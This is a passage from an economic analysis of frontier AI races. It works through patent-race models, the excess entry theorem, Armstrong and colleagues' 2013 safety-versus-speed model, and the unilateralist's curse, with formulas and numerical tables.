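Whether AI developers resemble Loury's firms or Lee and Wilde's depends on what they can stop paying when a rival wins. A data centre is the clearest case of a committed cost, because a company that has built one or signed a long lease does not get the money back when a rival wins. Salaries and rented computing for experiments are closer to running costs, since a company can stop hiring or end a project.

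A developer pays some costs at the start and others for as long as the race lasts. Suppose that to work at intensity x, a firm in the earlier example pays 0.1x at the start and 0.9x per unit of time until the race ends. With two firms, the payment at the start is about a fifth of what each expects to spend, and going from two firms to five raises x only from 0.315 to 0.332. If the firm instead pays 0.5x at the start and 0.5x per unit of time, the payment at the start is about three fifths of expected spending with two firms, and going to five lowers x from 0.173 to 0.127. In this example, committing a modest share of spending at the start cancels most of Lee and Wilde's effect, and committing a large share reverses it.

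But not all spending on data centres works like Loury's x. If every serious developer needs a data centre of roughly the same minimum size, its cost is an entry fee like F, which keeps firms out without slowing those that enter. A company that loses the race can also recover some of the cost of its computers by using them to serve customers or renting them to the winner.

Lee and Wilde's result depends on running costs ending when somebody wins, but in a race without a clear end they might continue. Fudenberg and Koh treat a decision to stop as irreversible, because rebuilding teams and infrastructure could be very expensive. A developer in that position might keep paying its researchers after a rival's breakthrough if it expects another prize to follow.

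The effect of more rivals also depends on when the company learns of them. Loury's model suggests that a company planning its next data centre will build less if it expects many rivals. An unforeseen leak adds rivals after the company has paid for its current data centre. The company can then change only its running costs, so Lee and Wilde's reasoning applies and it has reason to speed up. It can't add a data centre within a few weeks, but it can move staff and computers from safety testing to the next model.

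## Free entry and too many developers, from 1986

The patent-race results above compare races with two, three or five firms, but don't explain how many firms would choose to join. Companies enter a market when they expect to profit from it, and *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) showed that this often brings in too many. Economists had usually presumed that it brings in about the right number. The paper's result, now known as the excess entry theorem, applies to firms that sell the same product and must each pay a set-up cost before selling.

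### Private gain and social gain

Suppose n identical firms each pay a set-up cost F and sell q units at a price P. Producing q units costs a firm C(q), and one more unit would cost c. Each firm's profit π is Pq − C(q) − F, and firms keep entering until π falls to zero.

A planner would consider the total benefit to firms and customers together, which is what all the units are worth to their buyers, minus every firm's costs. Another entrant sells q units, but the sales of each existing firm change by dq/dn, which is normally negative. Total sales therefore change by q + n·dq/dn. Since the last units are worth P each to their buyers, the total benefit changes by

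P(q + n·dq/dn) − C(q) − F − n·c·dq/dn = π + n(P − c)·dq/dn

The newcomer considers only its own profit, π. The other term is the loss to society from the sales its rivals no longer make, because each of those units was worth P to a customer and cost only c to produce. Mankiw and Whinston call this the business-stealing effect. Because it is negative, the total benefit is already falling when the last entrant just breaks even.

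The gap disappears if rivals' sales don't fall. It also disappears if the price equals c, because society then loses nothing when a rival sells one unit less.

Mankiw and Whinston's planner can limit the number of firms but can't set their prices. Suzumura and Kiyono (1987), in *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare*, considered a government that can also make firms sell at marginal cost, which is c here, and found that free entry still produces more firms than that government would choose.

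### Seven firms where three would do

Let the price be P = a − Q, where Q is total sales, and let firms have no running costs. Each firm chooses its own sales, q, taking its rivals' sales as given, and earns q(a − Q). Its revenue is highest when a − Q − q = 0. With n identical firms, Q = nq, so each sells a/(n + 1). The price is also a/(n + 1), so each firm earns a²/(n + 1)².

- Firms enter until revenue equals F, which gives (n + 1)² = a²/F.
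- The total benefit is (a²/2)[1 − 1/(n + 1)²] − nF, which is highest when (n + 1)³ = a²/F.

If a²/F = 64, as in the table (where a = 8 and F = 1), then n + 1 is 8 under free entry and 4 for the planner. Seven firms therefore enter, while the planner would choose three.

| Firm to enter | Price after it enters | Its revenue | What it adds to the total benefit, before its set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
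| 1st | 4.00 | 16.00 | 24.00 |
| 2nd | 2.67 | 7.11 | 4.44 |
| 3rd | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.56 |
| 4th | 1.60 | 2.56 | 0.72 |
| 7th | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

A firm enters if its revenue is at least 1, but the planner wants it to enter only if its contribution is at least 1. The fourth firm makes a profit of 1.56, and customers gain 2.48 because the lower price saves them money and lets them buy more. But the three existing firms together lose 4.32, so the total falls by 0.28. The fourth firm sells 1.6 units, 1.2 of which its rivals would otherwise have sold.

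Having seven firms instead of three wastes about 8 percent of the maximum value this market could produce. With lower set-up costs, the number of excess firms grows but the waste shrinks. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that when the planner would choose eight firms, twenty-six enter, and the loss is only 3.8 percent. The number of excess firms is therefore a poor measure of the harm, because each one matters more in a market that has room for only a few.

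The waste is much greater if firms form a cartel. Suppose they keep the price at 4 however many firms enter. Their combined revenue is then always 16, so sixteen firms enter and spend all of it on set-up costs, although one firm could have served every customer. This is Tullock's rent dissipation again, with set-up costs in place of lobbying.

In the original example, a licence fee of 2 would limit entry to three firms. Kim (2001), in *Excess Entry, Entry Regulation, and Entrant's Incentive*, objects to simply capping the number of firms, because an applicant would agree to produce more in exchange for permission to enter. Kim would therefore admit any firm that produces enough to make its entry worthwhile for society.

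### When too few firms enter

The first firm in the table is worth 24 to society but earns only 16. If the set-up cost were 20, nobody would enter, and society would miss out on a gain of 4. Mankiw and Whinston prove that when products are identical, free entry falls short of the planner's number by at most one firm. But that one firm can matter a lot. If a second firm's entry would start a price war that drove the price down to running cost, that firm would stay out, and customers would keep paying the monopoly price.

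The theorem already accounts for lower prices to users, so they don't overturn it by themselves, but product variety can. If customers value having different products to choose from, an entrant creates a benefit that it can't fully charge for. Mankiw and Whinston add this benefit as a third, positive term, and whether too many or too few firms enter then depends on whether it outweighs business stealing. It always does in one well-known model of demand, so too few firms enter, but they give another model in which business stealing is always larger and too many enter.

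Knowledge spillovers, the useful ideas that rivals pick up from a newcomer's research, also work against the theorem. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) shows that too few firms enter if these spillovers help rivals enough that a newcomer raises their sales instead of stealing their business. Research alone isn't enough to reverse the result. In *Symmetric Cournot Oligopoly and Economic Welfare*, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura let firms invest in cost-cutting research after they enter and still found excess entry.

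Hattori and Yoshikawa study firms that compete for customers while sharing a resource that makes all their products more attractive. In one version of their model, too many or too few firms may enter. In another, where firms commit in advance, too many enter and the shared resource declines, even if setting up costs nothing. Public trust in AI might be such a resource, since one developer's accident could drive customers away from all of them.

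### Too many firms in a patent race

Firms overspend in patent races, as Loury found, because each ignores the effect of its research on its rivals' chances. Free entry adds to the waste by bringing in too many firms. If each extra dollar of research always buys less than the one before, expected profit never reaches zero, so firms keep entering without limit. If each extra dollar buys more at first, which is more realistic for a laboratory, entry stops at a finite number of firms, each too small to be efficient.

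The example used earlier for Loury's model, with a prize of 1, shows how a firm can profit from joining while the total falls.

| Firms | Expected profit of each | Expected profit of all firms together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

A fifth firm can expect to gain 0.12, so it joins, but the firms' combined profit falls. If the discovery is worth no more to society than the prize, a single firm would be best. But inventors rarely earn the full value of their inventions. If the discovery were worth twenty times the prize to society, society would benefit from the fifth firm because the discovery would come sooner.

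In a patent race, an extra firm benefits society only by speeding up the discovery. An extra AI developer may do harm through the same speedup if a faster race leaves less time for safety work.

### The terms for frontier AI

Applying the theorem to frontier AI requires a figure for each of its terms, and most of these figures are missing. Even the number of firms is uncertain. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) names seven companies as examples of fierce competitors: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Free entry also gives seven firms in the worked market, but this is a coincidence. The paper's list leaves out Chinese developers, and it doesn't show how many of the seven companies have a real chance of leading.

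The set-up cost, F, is the best documented. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a state-of-the-art model is a reasonable starting point, although a developer must pay it again for each new generation. Choi and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that the computing used for the most powerful models had grown tenfold a year for a decade, and conclude that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. Bengio and colleagues estimate that set-up costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If costs rose by that much while the market in the worked example doubled in size, free entry would bring in five firms instead of seven, and the planner would want two.

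Total capital spending would overstate F, because a company uses the same data centres to train models and to serve customers. Part of what developers spend on chips is profit for the chip makers, which is a transfer and not a cost to society. *Social efficiency of entry with market leaders* notes that the theorem normally assumes perfect competition among the firms' suppliers, and the market for AI chips is far from perfectly competitive. If half of F were suppliers' profit, the planner would want four firms, but seven would still enter.

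If five laboratories each pay to discover the same training method, society pays five times for one discovery. Companies keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't reliably measure how often this happens. A leak can reduce this duplication and still make excess entry worse. If a leak halved the set-up cost for every developer in the worked example, the number of firms under free entry would rise from seven to ten, while the number a planner would choose would rise only from three to four.

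Margins determine how much business stealing harms society. The relevant margin is the price a customer pays for an AI system's answers minus the cost of the computing that produces them. Developers publish their prices but usually not those costs. A company-wide loss doesn't mean the margin is low, since the loss may come from spending on the next model. It also doesn't mean that nobody will enter, because investors consider future profits. Choi and colleagues report that the valuations of leading private laboratories have tended to double about every six months. Gan's model also has a business-stealing term, for winnings that one lab merely takes from another.

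Economists have estimated some of these terms for ordinary markets. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used data from 135 American cities to estimate how listening and revenue change with the number of stations. It then inferred the stations' costs by assuming that stations could enter freely, so if no more did, another one presumably wouldn't have covered its costs. This method would be hard to apply to AI because there are few markets to compare and companies may enter at a loss in the hope of much larger profits later.

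The benefits to users and to other researchers are just as hard to measure. Variety may add little if, as Choi and colleagues argue, developers build their systems in increasingly similar ways. Spillovers could be large, but they would have to be very large to justify free entry. In the worked example, the seventh firm is worth having only if the benefits it gives others for free are worth about 85 percent of its set-up cost. The same spillovers might also help a lagging developer become a viable contender. An economist's planner would count that as a gain unless the model included the danger.

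Once catastrophe risk is included, the planner should admit a developer only if its contribution plus its spillovers exceeds its set-up cost plus the expected harm to outsiders that it doesn't pay for. As an invented example, suppose there are no spillovers and a disaster would do outsiders harm worth 1,000 times the set-up cost.

| Added chance of disaster per developer | Expected harm to outsiders | Developers the planner wants |
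|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 | 2 |
| 1 percentage point | 10 | 1 |
| 2.5 percentage points | 25 | 0 |

Free entry still brings in seven developers in every row, because none of them pays for the harm. Even if every other term were known exactly, the right number would still be in doubt, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the added risk per developer. Within a range that serious people defend, that risk could change the right number from three developers to none.

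The table also assumes that each newcomer adds the same danger, which may not be true if only the leading system is dangerous. And if a careful newcomer takes customers from a careless rival, business stealing could make everyone safer. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes identical firms. Kim's argument for conditions on entry seems more useful here than a fixed number of firms, with a safety standard in place of a minimum output.

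### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival

Choi and colleagues use "entry" differently, to mean releasing a system in the first of their model's two periods. Both developers in the model already exist, so "excessive entry" means that firms release too early, not that too many companies exist.

Each system may be unsafe. If a firm releases its system at once, everyone learns by the end of the period whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If the firm waits, it can run tests, which catch some unsafe systems and never flag a safe one. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later. An unsafe release harms society, and the firm pays for only part of the damage.

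In the following example, each firm's system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and two firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The whole market is worth 100 per period to firms with safe systems. If the systems prove unsafe, a firm alone in the market must pay 1,000, and two firms must pay 500 each. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods.

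| Tests and first mover's later share | Both wait | Both release now | It releases alone | It waits, rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests, 70% | 45 | 40 | 53 | 27 |
| Perfect tests, 58% | 45 | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| Tests miss 8% of unsafe systems, 51% | 37 | 40 | 36 | 44 |

With perfect tests, the firms would do best to wait, since releasing a system reveals nothing that a test wouldn't. But if the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market, each firm earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early and get 40 instead of the 45 they would get by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the first mover keeps 58 percent, a firm wants to release early only if it expects its rival to do so. This is a Stag Hunt like the earlier one, and Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome, in which both release early, to a fear of missing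 out.

The last row has the opposite problem. Tests are imperfect and going first brings almost no advantage, so each firm would like its rival to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both wait and get 37, although both would get 40 if they released immediately. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. Waiting lowers both firms' profits, but society is better off for it if a disaster would do enough damage and the two periods matter about equally.

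A larger first-mover advantage makes a race to the bottom more likely, and so does greater similarity between the systems. When the systems are similar, if one is safe the other probably is too, and a firm that waits will then face a rival with an established lead. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the typical problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that firms wait whether or not they compete. But they derived this pattern for a case where liability equals one period's monopoly profit and a system is more likely to be unsafe than safe, so it may not hold for a small chance of a very large disaster.

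Their model adds to the theorem by showing that rivalry can distort the timing of a release even if the number of firms is right. It never has more than two developers, so it can't test whether a third adds danger. A disaster in the model also ends when the firm withdraws its system, unlike the catastrophes in which everyone loses permanently.

Choi and colleagues suggest making firms liable for more of the harm and giving public support to open-weight models to weaken the first mover's advantage. The second idea may conflict with the excess entry theorem. Free access to good weights would make an early release less valuable, but it would also lower the cost of entering the market.

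## The 2013 model of AI teams trading safety for speed

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which several later models build on, allows any number of developers, unlike the release model of Choi and colleagues. Each team chooses only how much safety to give up for speed.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish their AIs, so their safety levels don't directly affect the risk of disaster.

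A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

The other important number is µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with a totally safe team of the highest capability by dropping all its precautions. At µ = 4, doing so makes up only a quarter of the capability gap between them.

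### When no team knows its own capability

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to reality, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that now test their own models and read each other's published results are presumably closer to the other two cases below.

Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the cut brings an expected gain of εes/µ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

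s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is above 1.

The number of teams affects how much a team cuts safety only by changing the loss it expects from cutting. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, but the best scores are also closer together. When every capability is equally likely, these two effects cancel out, so a small cut in safety is as likely to turn defeat into victory against nine rivals as against one. But a team with more rivals is less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, as in the raffle contest, so it cuts safety more.

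Only the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) matters, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two with an enmity of 1. All teams choose total safety until n exceeds µ/e.

### When each team knows only its own capability

Now a team can adjust its safety to its own capability x. If every team chooses s = kx with the same k, the most capable team wins. A team's chance of winning is then the chance that all its n − 1 rivals are weaker, which is (x/µ)^(n−1).

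A team's score rises by 1 − k with each unit of capability. By cutting its safety by ε, a team can therefore overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. Its chance of winning rises by

(n − 1)·x^(n−2)/µ^(n−1) · ε/(1 − k).

Multiplying this by the value of winning, ekx, and setting the result equal to the expected loss, ε(x/µ)^(n−1), leaves ek(n − 1) = 1 − k. It follows that

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is above 1.

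Teams take risks to make up for low capability, so a team that is capable enough takes none. At e = 0.5, the threshold is a capability of 1.5 with one rival and 3 with four.

### When every team knows every capability

In this case the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. If the second team loses, it gets (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety. To win, it would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and would get about s − Δ. It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can safely choose

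s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is above e.

For example, if the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team then gets 0.3 by losing and would get no more by winning.

This is the safest equilibrium. When the enmity e is below 1, there are also equilibria in which the second team is so reckless that it would rather lose than win, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. In the worst of these, the leader's safety is Δ, the same as if e were 1. The safest equilibrium is more plausible, because a team has no good reason to choose a safety level at which it would regret winning.

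### The risk with two teams and with five

To find the overall risk of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Writing D for en − e + 1, the results are:

- no information: 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en
- private information: 1 − nµ/((n + 1)D) if µ is below D, and otherwise D^n/((n + 1)µ^n)
- public information: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e, and otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n)

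(The 2013 text prints nµ in the private case as "µn", which means µ times n and not µ to the power n.)

| Enmity e | µ | No information: 2 teams | 5 teams | Private: 2 teams | 5 teams | Public: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 20% | 8.3% | 33% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% | 56% | 72% | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 12% | 27% |

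Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate µ or e for real developers, so these percentages show only how the risk changes. With public information, more teams always raise the risk, because the average lead of the best team over the second is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows. With no information, more teams raise the risk once n exceeds µ/e. In the last row µ/e is 8, so the ninth team is the first to raise the risk, from 0 to 11 percent.

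The table also shows that teams are safest when they know nothing, which the 2013 paper calls the curse of too much information. Whether private or public information is worse depends on µ and e. If capability matters a great deal, private information is much safer. At e = 1 and µ = 10, two teams run a risk of 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. With private information, the winner takes risks only if all the teams are weak, which is unlikely when µ is high. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which can happen even when both teams are very capable.

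### Why extra teams can make a race safer

In one case in the table, with private information, e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk instead falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues say this is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

But more rivals also make each team more willing to take risks. A team takes risks if its capability is below a threshold, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The winner takes a risk only if all the teams are below the threshold, and the chance of this rises from 14 percent with two teams (0.375²) to 24 percent with five (0.75⁵). The overall risk still falls because, when all five teams are below the threshold, the best is usually only a little below it and so is nearly safe. When the winner does take a risk, the chance of disaster averages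 33 percent with two teams and 17 percent with five.

The benefit doesn't last as more teams join. At the same e and µ, the risk is 3.1 percent with three or four teams, 6.4 percent with six, 12.5 percent with seven and 34 percent with ten. The capability level below which teams take risks rises by 0.5 with each new team. It reaches µ with seven teams, and with more than seven, even the strongest possible team takes risks.

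Extra teams help only in a race that is already fairly safe. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is about 5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use for this exception, because splitting up a team would help only in very specific situations and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

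### A ceiling on capability

The result about the number of teams depends most on the assumption that no team's capability can exceed µ. With more teams, capabilities are closer together below that limit, so the gap between the best two shrinks.

In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) studied how the distribution of luck changes the effect of adding players. They use b_n for the extra chance of winning that a player gains from a little more effort. In the 2013 model with no information, a team that cuts safety a little raises its chance of winning in the same way, so the equilibrium condition becomes s = 1/(e·n·b_n). When all capability levels are equally likely, b_n is always 1/µ, so n·b_n rises with every added team and safety falls. Ryvkin and Drugov show that n·b_n also rises if luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve),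 but falls if it follows a Pareto distribution, in which extremely high values are rare but not negligible.

The exponential distribution falls between these cases and has no ceiling. A team that has reached a given level has the same chance of being at least one unit above it, whatever the level. If capability follows this distribution, neither the leader's average lead nor n·b_n depends on the number of teams. With e = 1 and an average capability of 0.5, as in the first row of the table, the risk is 50 percent with no information and 57 percent with public information, whether there are two teams or fifty.

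With a Pareto distribution, extra teams can make the race safer even if no team has any information. Suppose e = 1 and the chance that a team's capability exceeds x is 0.5/x, for any x above 0.5. Then total safety is an equilibrium with five teams but not with two. With five teams, the most capable is often so far ahead that a small cut in safety would rarely change who wins.

It isn't clear which distribution suits AI. If all developers depend on the same chips and published methods, a ceiling seems reasonable. If success depends on a rare discovery, high values are probably more common than the 2013 model allows. Ryvkin and Drugov cite evidence that the value of inventions is distributed this way, because most attempts fail and a few succeed enormously.

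### Weak newcomers, mergers and unequal enmity

The model also assumes that a newcomer is on average as capable as the other teams, and that its capability is independent of theirs. With public information, the result depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose e = 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the risk is 70 percent. Adding any number of newcomers at 0.5 leaves the risk unchanged. A newcomer at 0.8 raises it to 90 percent, as would a leak that raised the second team to 0.8 without adding anyone. A newcomer at 1.5 leads by 0.6 and lowers the risk to 40 percent. With no information, teams respond to the number of rivals, since any rival might be the strongest.

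This complicates the advice that teams should merge, because the formulas treat a merger only as one team fewer. With teams at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the risk is 70 percent. If the leader absorbs the second team, its lead grows to at least 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent or less. If the second and third teams merge instead and reach 0.8, there is also one team fewer, but the risk rises to 90 percent. A comment on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also argues for mergers, but on the grounds that larger teams are more capable, so the largest loses less by putting effort into safety.

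The model also assumes that all teams have equal enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest relaxing. With public information, each rival limits the leader's safety level to the rival's distance behind the leader divided by the rival's enmity, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose the leader is at 0.9, the second team is at 0.6 with an enmity of 0.5, and the third is at 0.5 with an enmity of 1. The second team would limit the leader's safety level to 0.6, but the third limits it to 0.4. A hostile team in third place can thus reduce the leader's safety more than a friendlier one in second, and a team with no enmity doesn't reduce it at all, however close it is.

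Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the model to study an agreement that would lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the winner gives away half the prize, and the teams consider the donation only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls by 44 percent. For five teams with no information, e = 1 and µ = 1, that lowers the risk from 80 to 64 percent. Bova and colleagues also find that firms gain more from such a clause when more firms are competing, because the race they would avoid is more dangerous. However, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a newcomer could block it by refusing.

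### What a cut in safety costs a team

Like the raffle contest over skipped safety work, the 2013 model leaves out the customers a careless company may lose and the lawsuits it may face. Suppose that giving up all safety lowers a team's payoff by 0.05 whether or not it wins, and that smaller cuts lower it proportionally less. With no information and with e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 45 percent with two teams and 75 percent with five, compared with 50 and 80 percent without this penalty. Adding three teams still raises the risk by 30 percentage points.

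A larger penalty for giving up safety can change the result. If giving up all safety carries a penalty of 0.2, the formula sets the safety level of five teams at 0.4, but each team would do better by being totally safe, even though it would almost certainly lose. A team with little chance of winning has little to gain from ruining its reputation. Later models, including *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), which concerns two states, also vary how much speed a team gains by giving up safety.

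Teams in the 2013 model also choose one safety level for the whole race. Another comment on *AI arms race* objects that a company may become much more careful once its leaders believe their current work could be catastrophic. The comment offers this as a reason to doubt that teams become more dangerous by learning their own capability. It seems a weaker objection to the result about the number of teams, since a close rival would still give the company a reason to hurry.

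### A single winner

The team with the highest score takes the whole prize, even if its lead is tiny. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post, argues that this abrupt jump from losing to winning makes such races so dangerous. A tiny cut in safety is almost always worth making if it brings certain victory, but if luck also plays a part, the same cut only slightly improves the team's chance of winning.

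The post derives a rule for two developers in that smoother race. Suppose a developer could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 50.5 percent, a relative gain of 1 percent, by lowering the chance that its AI is safe from 80 to 79.6 percent, a relative loss of 0.5 percent. It should do so only if it values its rival's victory less than about half as much as its own. If the rival is far more careful, the developer may value the rival's victory more than its own, in which case it should slow down.

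Adding teams raises the risk even without the cliff. It does so in the version with no information, where teams are unsure who will win, and in the raffle contest described earlier, where only the winner's shortcuts are dangerous. The increase in the raffle contest is smaller, from 33 percent with two developers to 44 percent with five. If several developers can profit from the technology, losing is less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

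The case for keeping teams ignorant of each other is weaker. A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that better information about rivals is probably not a problem, because in reality the winner is uncertain and coming second can still be very profitable.

### Leaving the race

Competing costs nothing in the 2013 model, so all n teams take part. Naudé and Dimitri found that if teams must invest in research to compete, only the most competitive ones do. The 2013 formulas show how such a cost limits the risk from additional teams. If teams have no information and e and µ are both 1, each team's expected payoff is 1/n², which is 0.25 with two teams, 0.11 with three and 0.06 with four. If competing costs 0.1, three teams enter and a fourth stays out, so the risk stays at 67 percent however many others would like to join. A leak that lowered the cost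 to 0.05 would bring in the fourth team and raise the risk to 75 percent.

Teams in the 2013 model also can't drop out after learning how far behind they are, though *Information Hazards in AI Races* identifies dropping out as one way that information can lower risk. They can't all agree to build nothing, either. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the 2013 race is static, so it can't show how firms respond to each other over time. In their model, two firms can stop, and each sees at once whether the other has. Information then makes the race safer, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow. They add that the same reasoning extends to more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the last one left prefers to stop too. Extra firms then need not prevent a halt, provided that all of them are rational and none can continue in secret.

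## Restraint among many actors, from 2016

In the models so far, developers endanger everyone because they want to win. But actors who want only the common good can also do harm if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg give an example in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), in which a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

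### The most optimistic actor decides

Suppose an act would do more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates the act's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each has probability p of wrongly judging the act worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5 percent, that chance is 14 percent with three actors and 40 percent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their main example, a single actor errs 16 percent of the time, and with four actors the chance that at least one errs is about 50 percent.

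This problem doesn't affect good acts, because somebody will almost certainly go ahead. The reverse problem arises when any one actor can block a good act, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. A pause in AI development is similar, because a single developer can spoil it by carrying on. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile pause, the pause fails about 40 percent of the time, even though none of them is selfish.

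A leak can add to the danger without changing the race, so the number of viable contenders is the wrong measure here. A group with a stolen copy of a model may have no hope of building a better one, but it can still publish the copy or use it recklessly.

### When actors make the same mistakes

AI developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are probably not independent. The table shows how much this matters when errors follow a normal distribution and each actor alone would err 5 percent of the time. In the middle column, half the variance of each actor's error comes from a source they all share.

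| Actors | Someone acts, independent errors | Half the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 34% | 5% |

The number of actors matters less when they share the same errors, but sharing errors doesn't improve anyone's judgment. Ten actors with identical errors behave like one, so none of them objects when the others are wrong.

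Developers may also share a bias towards optimism. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never become able to carry out a project because they decided early that it was a bad idea. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is presumably less likely to start a company that builds it. If so, each developer's chance of error may be well above 5 percent, and their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

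### Remedies and objections

Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. Sharing may not settle the disagreement, and it may be impossible if disclosing the evidence is itself the dangerous act.

Actors can also require a higher estimate before they act. Each assumes that everyone else judged the act less favourably, and goes ahead only if it still seems worthwhile. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four actors is to act only on estimates above 1. For the harmful act in the table, whose true value is −1.64, this reduces the chance that at least one of them goes ahead from 19 percent to less than 2 percent. But they also miss more opportunities, carrying out a mildly good act, worth 0.5, in 77 percent of cases instead of 99 percent.

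The remaining remedy is for actors to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the law or to a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed it under guidelines agreed at a conference in Asilomar the next year. If three actors each err independently 5 percent of the time, a majority errs only 0.7 percent of the time. A vote helps much less if the voters share the same errors, and it is unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether to include a country that intends to ignore the result, and whether to include everyone affected.

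History also provides an objection. Daniel Ellsberg gave the press secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the majority in such cases might not have improved history overall. They reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, so that the curse partly corrected for this. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses their concession against them.

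Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often already deal with the problem. For example, a researcher can send a promising drug forward for testing despite possible side effects, because later trials should catch them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and describes future AI as all three.

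*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, raises an objection that is more troubling for AI. Norms against acting alone also help powerful groups stick together, including criminal cartels that society would prefer to see break up. An agreement among leading AI companies to hold back could protect the public or shield the companies from competition.

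### What keeps rivals from cheating

Economists have a standard condition for restraint among selfish rivals, which comes from companies that keep their prices high. Suppose N equal firms share a profit of 1 per period, so each earns 1/N. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole profit for one period, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a unit of profit one period from now. Keeping to the high price is worth (1/N)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 1. Restraint therefore pays if

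δ ≥ (N − 1)/N.

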